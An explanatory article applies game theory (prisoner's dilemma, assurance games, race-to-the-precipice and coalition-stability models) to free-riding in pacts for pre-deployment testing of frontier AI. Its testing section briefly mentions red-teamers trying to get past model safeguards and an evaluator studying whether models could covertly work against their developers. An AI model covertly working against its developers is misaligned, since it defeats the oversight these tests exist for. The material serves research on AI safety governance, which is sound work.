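# Free-riding and coalition formation in frontier AI safety agreements

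## What a testing pact asks of a firm, and the game theory needed to study it

In a frontier AI safety agreement, companies that build the most capable AI models take costly precautions together. The best known is pre-deployment testing, which means checking a model for dangerous capabilities and failures before its developer releases it or puts it to wide use. Every company gains when the others test, but each may gain more by free-riding, which means benefiting from the others' safety efforts without contributing its own.

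Suppose a laboratory has just finished a model and its nearest rival is some months behind. Under a pact, the laboratory must test the model before release, with outsiders taking part. The model may earn little for days or weeks, the outsiders will see things the laboratory would prefer to hide, and the laboratory may have to hold the model back depending on the results. If it skips the test, it avoids all of this and still benefits from whatever safety the rival's tests bring.

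### How a test runs

Testing starts inside the company. Staff check whether the model refuses harmful requests, and specialists called red-teamers try to get past its safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questions. Much of the testing still happens in-house, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Some of it draws on customers. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model.

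Outside testers come from governments, nonprofits and private firms. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The nonprofits include METR, which studies how far AI systems can act on their own, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. The developer decides which of them can test its models. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before.

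Evaluators want a copy of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and CAISI's agreements also allow for tests in classified settings. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and a "railfree" version, presumably one without guardrails. It also saw the raw chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the work.

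The testers mainly check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and look for signs that people could lose control of it. To test GPT-5.5's cyber abilities, OpenAI used hacking puzzles and a cyber range, a simulated network for practice attacks. CAISI, UK AISI and Irregular, a private evaluator, made their own assessments. Loss of control is harder to test with puzzles. Apollo Research, one of four outside assessors that OpenAI named in November 2026, will study whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether existing safeguards would detect it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

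Developers largely decide for themselves what to do after a bad result. In the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies agreed to set thresholds above which they would treat a risk as intolerable unless they had reduced it, and each company wrote its own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count by METR, which found that nine of twelve published company policies had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. The thresholds also differ in substance. For cyber risk, OpenAI has two levels and Google DeepMind has one. Anthropic had left its own undecided and dropped the category in February 2026.

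A developer can also adjust a model's safeguards instead of halting. When tests put the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 5 above those of one earlier model and below those of another, Anthropic gave it the safeguards of a third, Claude Fable 5, with one restriction loosened. A test can also end without a result. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, and Anthropic released the model anyway. So a pact may impose little on a firm if it requires a test but does not specify what the firm must do afterwards.

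### What a test costs

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is the best collection of testing durations, though it is secondhand. miclchen compiled it with help from an AI model, using developers' system cards and evaluators' reports, and it covers only models with published figures. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR had seven days with an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5, two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and three weeks with GPT-5. By comparison, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk.

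These periods overstate the delay if the company would have spent the same days preparing its launch. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. A laboratory whose rival is months behind would keep its lead even after a delay of about four weeks, the European figure. A bad result that takes months to fix is a greater threat to that lead. A firm considering a pact therefore has to count what it would lose by testing, plus the probability of a bad result times what it would lose by acting on that result.

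The money and staff needed are harder to estimate. Neither NIST's announcement nor miclchen's collection gives the cost of testing one model, but there are figures for building the capacity to test. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, for a programme that goes well beyond pre-release tests. Funding arrangements also vary. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and computing credits (METR, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). Anthropic pays Accenture, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported the company's view that pooled or government funding would be better.

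Secrecy is another problem, because the information an evaluator needs to judge a risk is often what a competitor would most like to know. The clearest example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is a study of research speed rather than a pre-release test. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Members of a pact would face the same problem, since each would want to know that the others' tests were real while revealing little about its own.

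Delayed revenue is the last item, and again neither NIST nor miclchen gives an amount. Part of it is the income lost during the days of waiting. The rest is competitive loss, the business a firm loses to rivals that don't test. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the first company to market may gain early access to scarce hardware, data and talent, as well as customers who find it hard to switch. They also concede that moving first is not always an advantage, since in some markets the follower does better by copying the leader's research and learning from its mistakes. If AI is such a market, competitive loss is small and the case for skipping tests is much weaker.

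### Three kinds of agreement

In a testing pact, each firm promises its competitors that it will test, and it can make its promise conditional on theirs. Models of coalition formation describe this kind of agreement. Such a pact is in tension with antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from colluding at the public's expense, but Askell and colleagues point out that firms that agree not to compete on safety can still compete on research.

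A firm can also make an agreement with a government. By May 2026 the five leading American laboratories had each agreed to let CAISI evaluate models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Each agreement is voluntary and involves only one company and the government. The government learns what the model can do without rivals necessarily learning anything.

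In parallel public pledges, several firms announce similar intentions, each in its own words. These pledges don't commit a firm to any particular party, and each firm can revise its text alone. The company policies that followed the Seoul commitments are pledges of this kind. Real arrangements can mix kinds of agreement. In September 2026, for example, six firms signed a single text with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as part of a self-regulatory framework.

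### Two games

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A *payoff* is the value of an outcome to one player, counting everything that player cares about. For a laboratory that tests while its rival does not, the payoff is the value of the reduced danger minus the cost of testing and of losing customers.

A *dominant strategy* is a choice that leaves a player better off than any alternative would, whatever the others do. Skipping tests is dominant for a laboratory if it does better by skipping whether its rival tests or skips. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. If neither laboratory would gain by being the only one to test, it is an equilibrium for both to skip, even if each would prefer that both tested.

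A *public good* benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. If a firm's test catches a fault that would have caused a disaster and a backlash against the whole industry, its rivals also avoid the backlash, without paying for the test. Testing is only partly a public good, because a safer product may also bring more sales and fewer lawsuits, which benefit only the firm that tested it.

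Some invented numbers show the difference between the two games. Suppose each test is worth *b* = 3 to each of two laboratories, A and B, because it lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt both. Each test costs the tester *c* = 4, net of what it recoups through sales and avoided lawsuits. If only one laboratory tests, business worth *l* = 1 moves from it to the other. When both test, each gets 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. A lone tester gets 3 − 4 − 1 = −2, and the laboratory that skipped gets 3 + 1 = 4. When neither tests, both get 0. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

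| Prisoner's dilemma | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by skipping and 2 by testing. If B skips, A gets 0 by skipping and −2 by testing. Skipping is dominant for A, and by symmetry for B, so the only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where both do worse than if both had tested. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. It arises whenever *b* is less than *c* + *l*, so that each firm does better by skipping whatever the other does, and 2*b* is more than *c*, so that both do better if both test than if neither does.

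Two tests may achieve more than twice what one does. If one untested model is enough to cause the disaster, for example, a single careful laboratory gives little protection. To model this, we add a further 3 to each laboratory's payoff when both test and leave everything else unchanged.

| Assurance game | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 5, 5 | −2, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

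A now does better by testing if B tests, 5 against 4, but still does better by skipping if B skips. Neither choice is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one in which both test and one in which neither does. This is the *assurance game*, and A's choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B testing. Testing brings A 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average and skipping brings 4*p*, so testing is better only if *p* is above two thirds. A laboratory that thinks its rival is only 50% likely to test will therefore skip, even though it would test if it were sure its rival would too.

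In the assurance game, a pact can work without penalties if each laboratory can see that the other is testing, so outside evaluators who may publish their findings help a great deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, evaluators alone change nothing, because a laboratory that is certain its rival will test skips its own test and gets a payoff of 4 instead of 2. The pact then also needs something that changes the payoffs, such as a fine, a lost contract or the prospect of later retaliation.

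Askell and colleagues name five conditions that favour cooperation, and all five fit into these tables. High trust raises *p*. Shared upside raises the payoff when both firms test, low exposure brings the lone tester's −2 closer to zero, low advantage reduces the lone skipper's 4, and shared downside lowers the payoff when both skip from 0 to a negative number. Enough shared upside, low exposure and low advantage can turn the first table into the second.

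Which game the frontier companies are playing depends on the size of their real payoffs, and there is little published evidence on those. Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom on safety as having a single equilibrium, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. But their definition of a collective action problem also covers the assurance game. It relaxes an older definition, in which each party gains by defecting "regardless of what others do", to include parties who defect because of what they expect others to do. The companies' own statements fit the assurance game slightly better. Anterola and colleagues quote a Google DeepMind statement that its precautions protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, which is the assumption behind the extra 3. But a firm can believe that and still find that the gain from skipping is larger.

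Askell and colleagues note that the further ahead a laboratory is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. If the lead is so wide that neither laboratory can win business from the other by skipping tests, *l* is zero. In the assurance game, testing is then the better choice when the probability that the rival tests is above one third, rather than two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, skipping is still better even when *l* is zero, because it yields 3 rather than 2 if the rival tests and 0 rather than −1 if it does not.

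## Why a firm may decline to join

Frontier AI has more than two developers, so a firm that tests keeps only a small part of the benefit. For illustration, suppose there are six identical firms. A test costs the firm that runs it 10 and is worth 3 to each firm, or 18 in all.

A firm that tests alone gets 3 − 10 = −7. If all six test, each gets 18 − 10 = 8. But if the other five test, the sixth gets 15 by not testing. Each firm does 7 better by not testing, whatever the others do, so nobody tests and everyone gets 0.

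Suppose the firms also compete, and a firm that tests loses business worth 1 to each rival that doesn't. If *k* of the other five firms test, a firm that joins them gets 3(*k* + 1) − 10 − (5 − *k*), and a firm that stays out gets 3*k* + *k*.

| Other firms that test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from joining** | −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| **Payoff from staying out** | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |

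Joining now lowers a firm's payoff by 12, however many others have joined. This is the original 7 plus 5 in business that the firm either loses to rivals that don't test or could have taken from those that do. As more firms join, the first amount shrinks and the second grows, so they always add up to 5.

### Four reasons to stay out

A free-rider agrees testing is worthwhile but hopes the pact will succeed without its participation. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds the same problem in preparing for AI accidents, where firms invest too little because the benefits are diffuse and the costs concentrated. A free-rider would decline even if no rival could take its customers. It would join only if the pact would collapse without it, because refusing would then give it a payoff of 0 instead of 15, compared with 8 for joining.

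A firm that fears competitive loss may think its own test is worth the money but expect a rival to release first. Whether it joins should depend on which rivals are outside the agreement and how close they are. Some laboratory evidence suggests that position matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development under fixed rules, while the experimenters varied how risky the unsafe choice could become for the person making it. As the title states, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. The participants were individuals playing a game, though, not companies with boards and customers.

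The figure of −12 also holds only if the other firms don't react when one joins. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that, in a race to build artificial general intelligence, an actor makes its opponents substantially less likely to race by holding back, and may provoke the race it feared by racing. In the six-firm example, each further firm that joins is worth 4 to an existing member, so a firm would gain by joining if it expected more than three of the other five to follow.

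A firm may also decline because it thinks the danger is small. If it values each test at 1 rather than 3, it gets 6 − 10 = −4 when all six test, so it would rather have no pact. Persuading its rivals to join wouldn't change this, but evidence about the risk might. This reason applies even to firms with no interest in profit. Trout (2025) applies the unilateralist's curse to AI in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* If several well-meaning developers independently judge whether a system is safe, the most optimistic one determines whether it is released. If each of six firms has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, there is a 47% chance that at least one will.

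Finally, a firm may worry about what outside testing would expose. Testers may learn trade secrets, and a written warning from them could later help a plaintiff show that the company knew of a danger. A firm with this worry might test thoroughly with its own staff and still refuse to let outsiders in or publish results. There is little direct evidence of this motive in AI. The closest is McCandlish's defence of Anthropic's redactions, but that concerned a study of research speed. Nuclear power provides a clearer case. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. According to Trout, they abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners.

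### How to tell the reasons apart

Two offers would distinguish the four motives: a law that makes all six firms test, and a refund of the full 10 for one firm's test while its rivals carry on as before. The table starts from the example without competition and adds one motive at a time. It shows the firm's gain from the law, compared with nobody testing, and from the refund, compared with not testing.

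| Reason for declining | What changes in the example | Law for all six | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Nothing | +8 | +3 |
| Competitive loss | The firm loses 1 to each rival that doesn't test | +8 | −2 |
| Low estimate of risk | The firm values each test at 1 | −4 | +1 |
| Exposure | Outside testing costs the firm a further 9 | −1 | −6 |

The free-rider accepts both the law and the refund. The firm that fears competitive loss wants the law but rejects the refund, because the refund doesn't bring back its customers. The firm that sees little risk accepts the refund but rejects the law. The firm that fears exposure rejects both, but should accept either one if its own staff can run the test and keep the results private. These choices depend on the numbers used (with an exposure cost of 5 instead of 9, the firm that fears exposure would accept the law), and a real firm may have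 several motives at once.

Executives' statements are weaker evidence than their responses to an offer. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with two remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If they were sincere, neither man thinks the risk is negligible. But the remarks don't show whether a firm that declined to join would be free-riding or avoiding a competitive loss, since a free-rider also prefers a pause by everyone to a pause by no one. Asking Hassabis whether he would pause if his rivals had already paused, and would stay paused whatever he did, would better distinguish the two motives.

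A firm's incentives can also change as the technology advances. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop a technology that becomes more dangerous as it improves, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. While the risk is low relative to the profit from going further, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if and only if the other does. A firm that refuses a pact today might therefore want one later simply because the risk has grown.

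### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of competitive loss in AI, describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

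Building a successful AI is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *es* to it, so it gains *εes*/*μ*. If the team wins, the cut also raises the chance of disaster by *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The risk of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win,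 and so less likely to suffer a disaster caused by its own safety cuts.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the result depends on the gap Δ between the two most capable teams. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety *s* only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams, so overtaking isn't worthwhile if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if the gap is wide enough. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

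Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following risks of disaster when *μ* = 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 6 teams, *e* = 1 | 83% | 86% | 86% |
| 6 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 67% | 76% | 72% |

In this table, lower enmity always reduces the risk and adding teams always increases it. But adding teams can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.7% with six. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

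Surprisingly, ignorance is safest, though moving from private to public knowledge can reduce the risk, as in both rows where *e* = 0.5. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model for two states by adding luck, so that the better performer doesn't always win. They found public knowledge of capabilities less dangerous than private knowledge unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Public knowledge makes rivals compete less if they are far apart and cut safety drastically if they are close, but the first effect is usually larger.

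These results are about knowing how capable a rival is, but a testing pact requires firms to know whether a rival has tested. Publishing a model's scores reveals both. Certifying only that the test took place does not tell two close rivals how close they are, but it gives outsiders less to check.

A larger limitation of the model as a guide to pacts is that it includes competitive loss but not free-riding. Safety's only drawback in the model is lost speed, so at *e* = 0 every team chooses complete safety. In the six-firm example, each firm would still be 7 better off by not testing even if there were no competition, so friendlier relations between firms would solve only part of the problem. The model's race also ends, whereas Askell and colleagues think AI companies may be in a perpetual contest to stay ahead.

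*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a pledge that deals with both problems. Firms promise to give away a large part of any extreme profits from AI. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lower enmity. The pledge also takes effect only if every competitor signs, so each firm compares everyone joining with no one joining, and can't benefit from the others' pledges without making its own.

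### What would make joining easier

Each of Askell and colleagues' five conditions for cooperation corresponds to part of a testing pact's design. Outside evaluators could raise trust by confirming that every member had tested, but in the six-firm example, as in the prisoner's dilemma, greater trust achieves nothing by itself.

Members could increase the shared benefit of testing by pooling their results. If one firm discovers a way past its own model's safeguards and the others can check their models for the same weakness, each test may be worth more than 3 to each firm. It would have to be worth more than 15 to each firm for joining to be a net gain. Short test periods with fixed limits would reduce how much a member could lose to rivals that don't test, and customers who refused to buy untested models would reduce the advantage of staying out. Together, these two changes could at most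 eliminate the competitive loss, which would reduce the net loss from joining from 12 to 7.

Conditions in the industry also matter, including the size of the leader's advantage, as Askell and colleagues noted. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technologies, adds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard holds back until it has caught up with the leader. A single firm that underrates the risk can make careful firms less willing to cooperate, since they expect it to cheat and profit from cheating. Firms that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate, because each can respond to a skipped test by skipping one of its own. But Askell and colleagues warn that if AI progress is very fast, a firm may gain so much from one breakthrough that its future dealings with the others hardly matter.

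### How much of the benefit goes to the tester

The example so far leaves out the benefits that go only to the tester, such as extra sales and avoided lawsuits. If these are worth more than 12, the company will test without any pact. Askell and colleagues think this is why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their safety failures lead to regulatory penalties, lawsuits and lost sales.

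The incentives for safety are weaker in AI. Most customers can't tell how safe a complex model is, and many of the people a model harms will not be its customers. A company also can't pay for damage beyond what it owns, so a very large disaster may cost it no more than a moderately large one. Based on 2025 finances, Trout judged that the biggest technology companies could meet a liability of $20 billion, but that many AI start-ups might not. He concluded, to his surprise, that inability to pay wasn't the industry's main problem. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover an accident.

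He puts more weight on the difference between ordinary failures and rare catastrophes. A chatbot that invents facts loses sales, so the company that fixes the problem gains an advantage over its rivals. Preventing a disaster that may never happen brings no such advantage, especially to a start-up that must grow quickly to keep its investors. If this is right, the tests a pact most needs to cover, such as those for biological weapons and loss of control, are the least profitable for a company to run. A company's careful work on everyday reliability is then weak evidence that it would join.

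The argument is more convincing than the evidence for it. Trout cites press reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband a team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research prioritized more. Fewer of them answered "much more" when the examples of safety research included biased AI, which he reads as a sign that firms neglect catastrophic risks in particular. But the survey did not measure what companies spent. Trout also works for an AI insurance company, and his article recommends compulsory insurance.

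### When one firm's accident harms them all

In the example, each test is worth 3 to each firm, partly because it helps prevent a backlash against the whole industry. A larger stake in avoiding that backlash doesn't necessarily persuade firms to join. Suppose a disaster at any firm would ruin all six, and this raises the value of each test to 9 per firm. If all six test, each gets 54 − 10 = 44, but a lone holdout gets 45 + 5 = 50, so each firm still prefers to leave the pact even though it has become far more valuable.

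Trout takes nuclear power as his precedent. The Three Mile Island accident damaged profits and slowed growth across the American nuclear industry, and nearly all of Japan's reactors stood idle for several years after the Fukushima accident in 2011. After Three Mile Island, American plant owners concluded that they were "hostages of each other" and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants and relies mainly on peer pressure. The industry's mutual insurer and a federal regulator reinforce that pressure. The insurer sells policies only to the institute's members and considers its inspections when setting premiums, and the regulator can revoke a plant's licence.

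AI firms would probably find it harder to police themselves than American nuclear utilities did. In 1979 the utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so one that spent more on safety lost few customers to one that spent less. AI firms compete for the same customers, and they would have to cooperate within antitrust law. Even the utilities created no effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident, although Congress had decided in 1975 that all plant operators must share the largest losses from an accident at any one plant.

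## How many firms a self-enforcing agreement can hold

In the six-firm example, a firm gains by dropping out if the others keep testing. If its exit would lead them to stop too, it would lose the benefit of their tests, so a pact may survive with nobody to enforce it. Economists have worked out how many members such a pact can have, first for cartels and then for environmental treaties.

### The stability test

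A cartel has much the same free-rider problem as a testing pact. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same price but produce as much as they like, so they always earn more than the members.

A member doesn't necessarily gain by leaving, however. Its departure makes the cartel smaller and lowers the price, and it may earn less outside the smaller cartel than it did inside the larger one. Let *In*(*m*) be what each member gets when there are *m* members, and *Out*(*m*) what each outsider gets. A coalition has *internal stability* if no member gains by leaving:

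*In*(*m*) ≥ *Out*(*m* − 1)

It has *external stability* if no outsider gains by joining:

*Out*(*m*) ≥ *In*(*m* + 1)

A coalition that meets both conditions is a self-enforcing agreement. Its members stay and the outsiders stay out, although no authority compels either.

d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a stable cartel always exists if the number of firms is finite. Start with a cartel of one firm. If no outsider wants to join, it is stable. If one does, the resulting cartel of two is internally stable, because a firm that gained by joining would lose by leaving. Keep adding firms in this way until nobody else wants to join or nobody is left. In their worked example this always stops at three members, however many firms the industry has beyond that. With infinitely many tiny firms no cartel is stable, because one departure has no effect on the price.

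*Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) and *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) apply this reasoning to pollution treaties, which no third party can enforce. Carraro and Siniscalco also require a coalition to be profitable, meaning that its members do better than they would with no agreement. They find that such coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries.

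### Applying the test to six firms

In the six-firm example without competitive loss, each test costs the firm that runs it 10 and is worth 3 to every firm. Members of a pact decide as a group and test only if testing makes them better off. If *m* members test, each gets 3*m* − 10, which is −1 with three members and 2 with four. The members therefore test only if there are at least four of them.

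| Members | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each member gets** | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **Each outsider gets** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 15 | – |
| **Total for all six firms** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 48 |

A pact of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would stop testing, and the firm that left would get 0 instead of 2. A fifth firm would get 5 by joining but already gets 12 outside, so it stays out. Pacts of five and six are not stable, because if one firm left, the others would still find it worthwhile to test. A firm that left a pact of six, for example, would get 15 instead of 8.

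More generally, if a test costs *c* and is worth *b* to each firm, the stable size is the smallest whole number at or above *c*/*b*. Here *c*/*b* is 10/3, or about 3.33, so the stable size is 4. A firm that leaves a larger pact gains 7, because the others carry on without it. A pact therefore holds only if it would collapse when any one member left.

Pacts of zero, one or two firms also pass the test, but only because one more member would change nothing. *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) excludes such cases by assuming that an indifferent player joins. Under that assumption, firms keep joining until four of the six are members.

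The four-member pact achieves 32 of a possible total of 48, but the two outsiders get 24 of that 32. Every firm would rather be an outsider, and the model doesn't determine which firms will be. If the firms decide one after another, the first two can refuse and leave the other four to form the pact. *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) describes the same incentive in models where countries decide in turn. Countries that move early commit to doing little, which puts pressure on the rest.

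The members gain 2 only because 3.33 is rounded up to 4. If each test were worth 5, exactly two members would be enough, and they would be no better off than with no pact. *International environmental negotiations* attributes the gains in simulated climate coalitions to the same "integer effect".

### Barrett's paradox

If each test is worth 1.7 to each firm instead of 3, the stable size is six, since 10/1.7 is 5.88, rounded up. Every firm stays because if one left, the other five would each get 8.5 − 10 = −1.5 from testing and would stop. But with all six testing, each firm gains only 10.2 − 10 = 0.2.

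| Value of a test to each firm | Stable number of members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total | Total if all six test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 52 | 156 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 42 | 84 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 48 |
| 2.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 13 | 15.6 |
| 1.7 | 6 | 0.2 | – | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Barrett called this the paradox of cooperation. As Finus and McGinty put it, stable coalitions are either small or, if they are large, improve little on having no cooperation. The small pacts in the table still achieve more in absolute terms than the large ones, but they fall further short of what all six could achieve. The shortfall is 104 for a pact of two and zero for a pact of six.

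A firm stays in the agreement only if the others would stop testing without it, and they would stop only if continuing would leave them worse off than not testing at all. When tests are barely worth their cost, the loss of one member makes the rest stop, but when tests are very valuable, even a few firms gain by continuing, so another can leave and still benefit from their tests.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, studied a more general version of the six-firm game. He found that even three countries cannot sustain full cooperation on some problems, while about 200 can on others, but only when the total gain from cooperating is small.

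He also asked whether it helps if countries always keep the agreements they sign. It doesn't in games like the six-firm example, because the worst a member can do by cheating is to act as it would outside the agreement. A threat that prevents members from leaving therefore also prevents them from cheating, and a norm of keeping agreements doesn't bind countries that never sign.

### Barrett's results when members choose how much to do

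In the six-firm example a firm either tests or doesn't, but a country can choose how much pollution to cut. A chapter from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, sets out one of Barrett's models with ten identical countries. Each country gains 10 for every unit of pollution that any of them removes, and removing *q* units costs the country that does it 0.25*q*²/2.

A country acting alone removes 40 units. Coalition members count the benefits to one another, so each of the *m* members removes 40*m* units. If one leaves, each of the others removes 40 fewer units, which reduces what the departing country can gain from their efforts. Putting these amounts into the test for internal stability gives (*m* − 1)(*m* − 3) ≤ 0, so a stable coalition can have no more than three countries. This limit does not depend on the number of countries, the benefit per unit or the cost parameter.

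With three members, each member removes 120 units and gets 4,600, while each outsider gets 6,200. An outsider that joined as a fourth member would get only 5,600. The total for all ten countries rises from 38,000 without an agreement to 57,200, compared with 200,000 if all ten cooperated. The stable agreement achieves about 12% of the possible improvement.

The limit of three depends on the assumed costs and benefits. If each further unit of pollution removed brings less benefit than the last, the stable number of members in Barrett's models can be anything from none to all. Under each of these assumptions, an agreement can do little when many countries are involved, because one departure harms the remaining members so little that they hardly respond to it.

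*International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022) reaches a similar result without assuming particular formulas. Large coalitions become stable only when cutting pollution becomes much cheaper, and countries could then get the same benefits by acting independently. Likewise, if a test cost less than 3, each of the six firms would run one without any agreement.

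### Firms that expect others to follow them out

The stability test assumes that a firm deciding whether to leave ignores any departures that might follow. Under *farsighted stability*, the firm also considers who would leave after it. Suppose all six firms are members and each test is worth 3. The first firm to leave gets 15, but the remaining five are not stable, so another leaves and four remain. The first firm then gets 12, which is still more than the 8 it got as a member, so the full pact is unstable even when firms are farsighted.

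The full pact of six holds if each test is worth 4. The ordinary stability condition then allows only three members, so a firm that left the full pact would set off departures until three remained, and it would end up with 12. As a member it gets 24 − 10 = 14, so all six stay. This runs counter to Barrett's paradox, because the full pact holds at the higher value and fails at the lower one.

The result depends on how quickly the others leave. Until a second firm leaves, the first to leave gets 20 rather than 12. If that period lasted a year, the firm might well accept a lower payoff afterwards.

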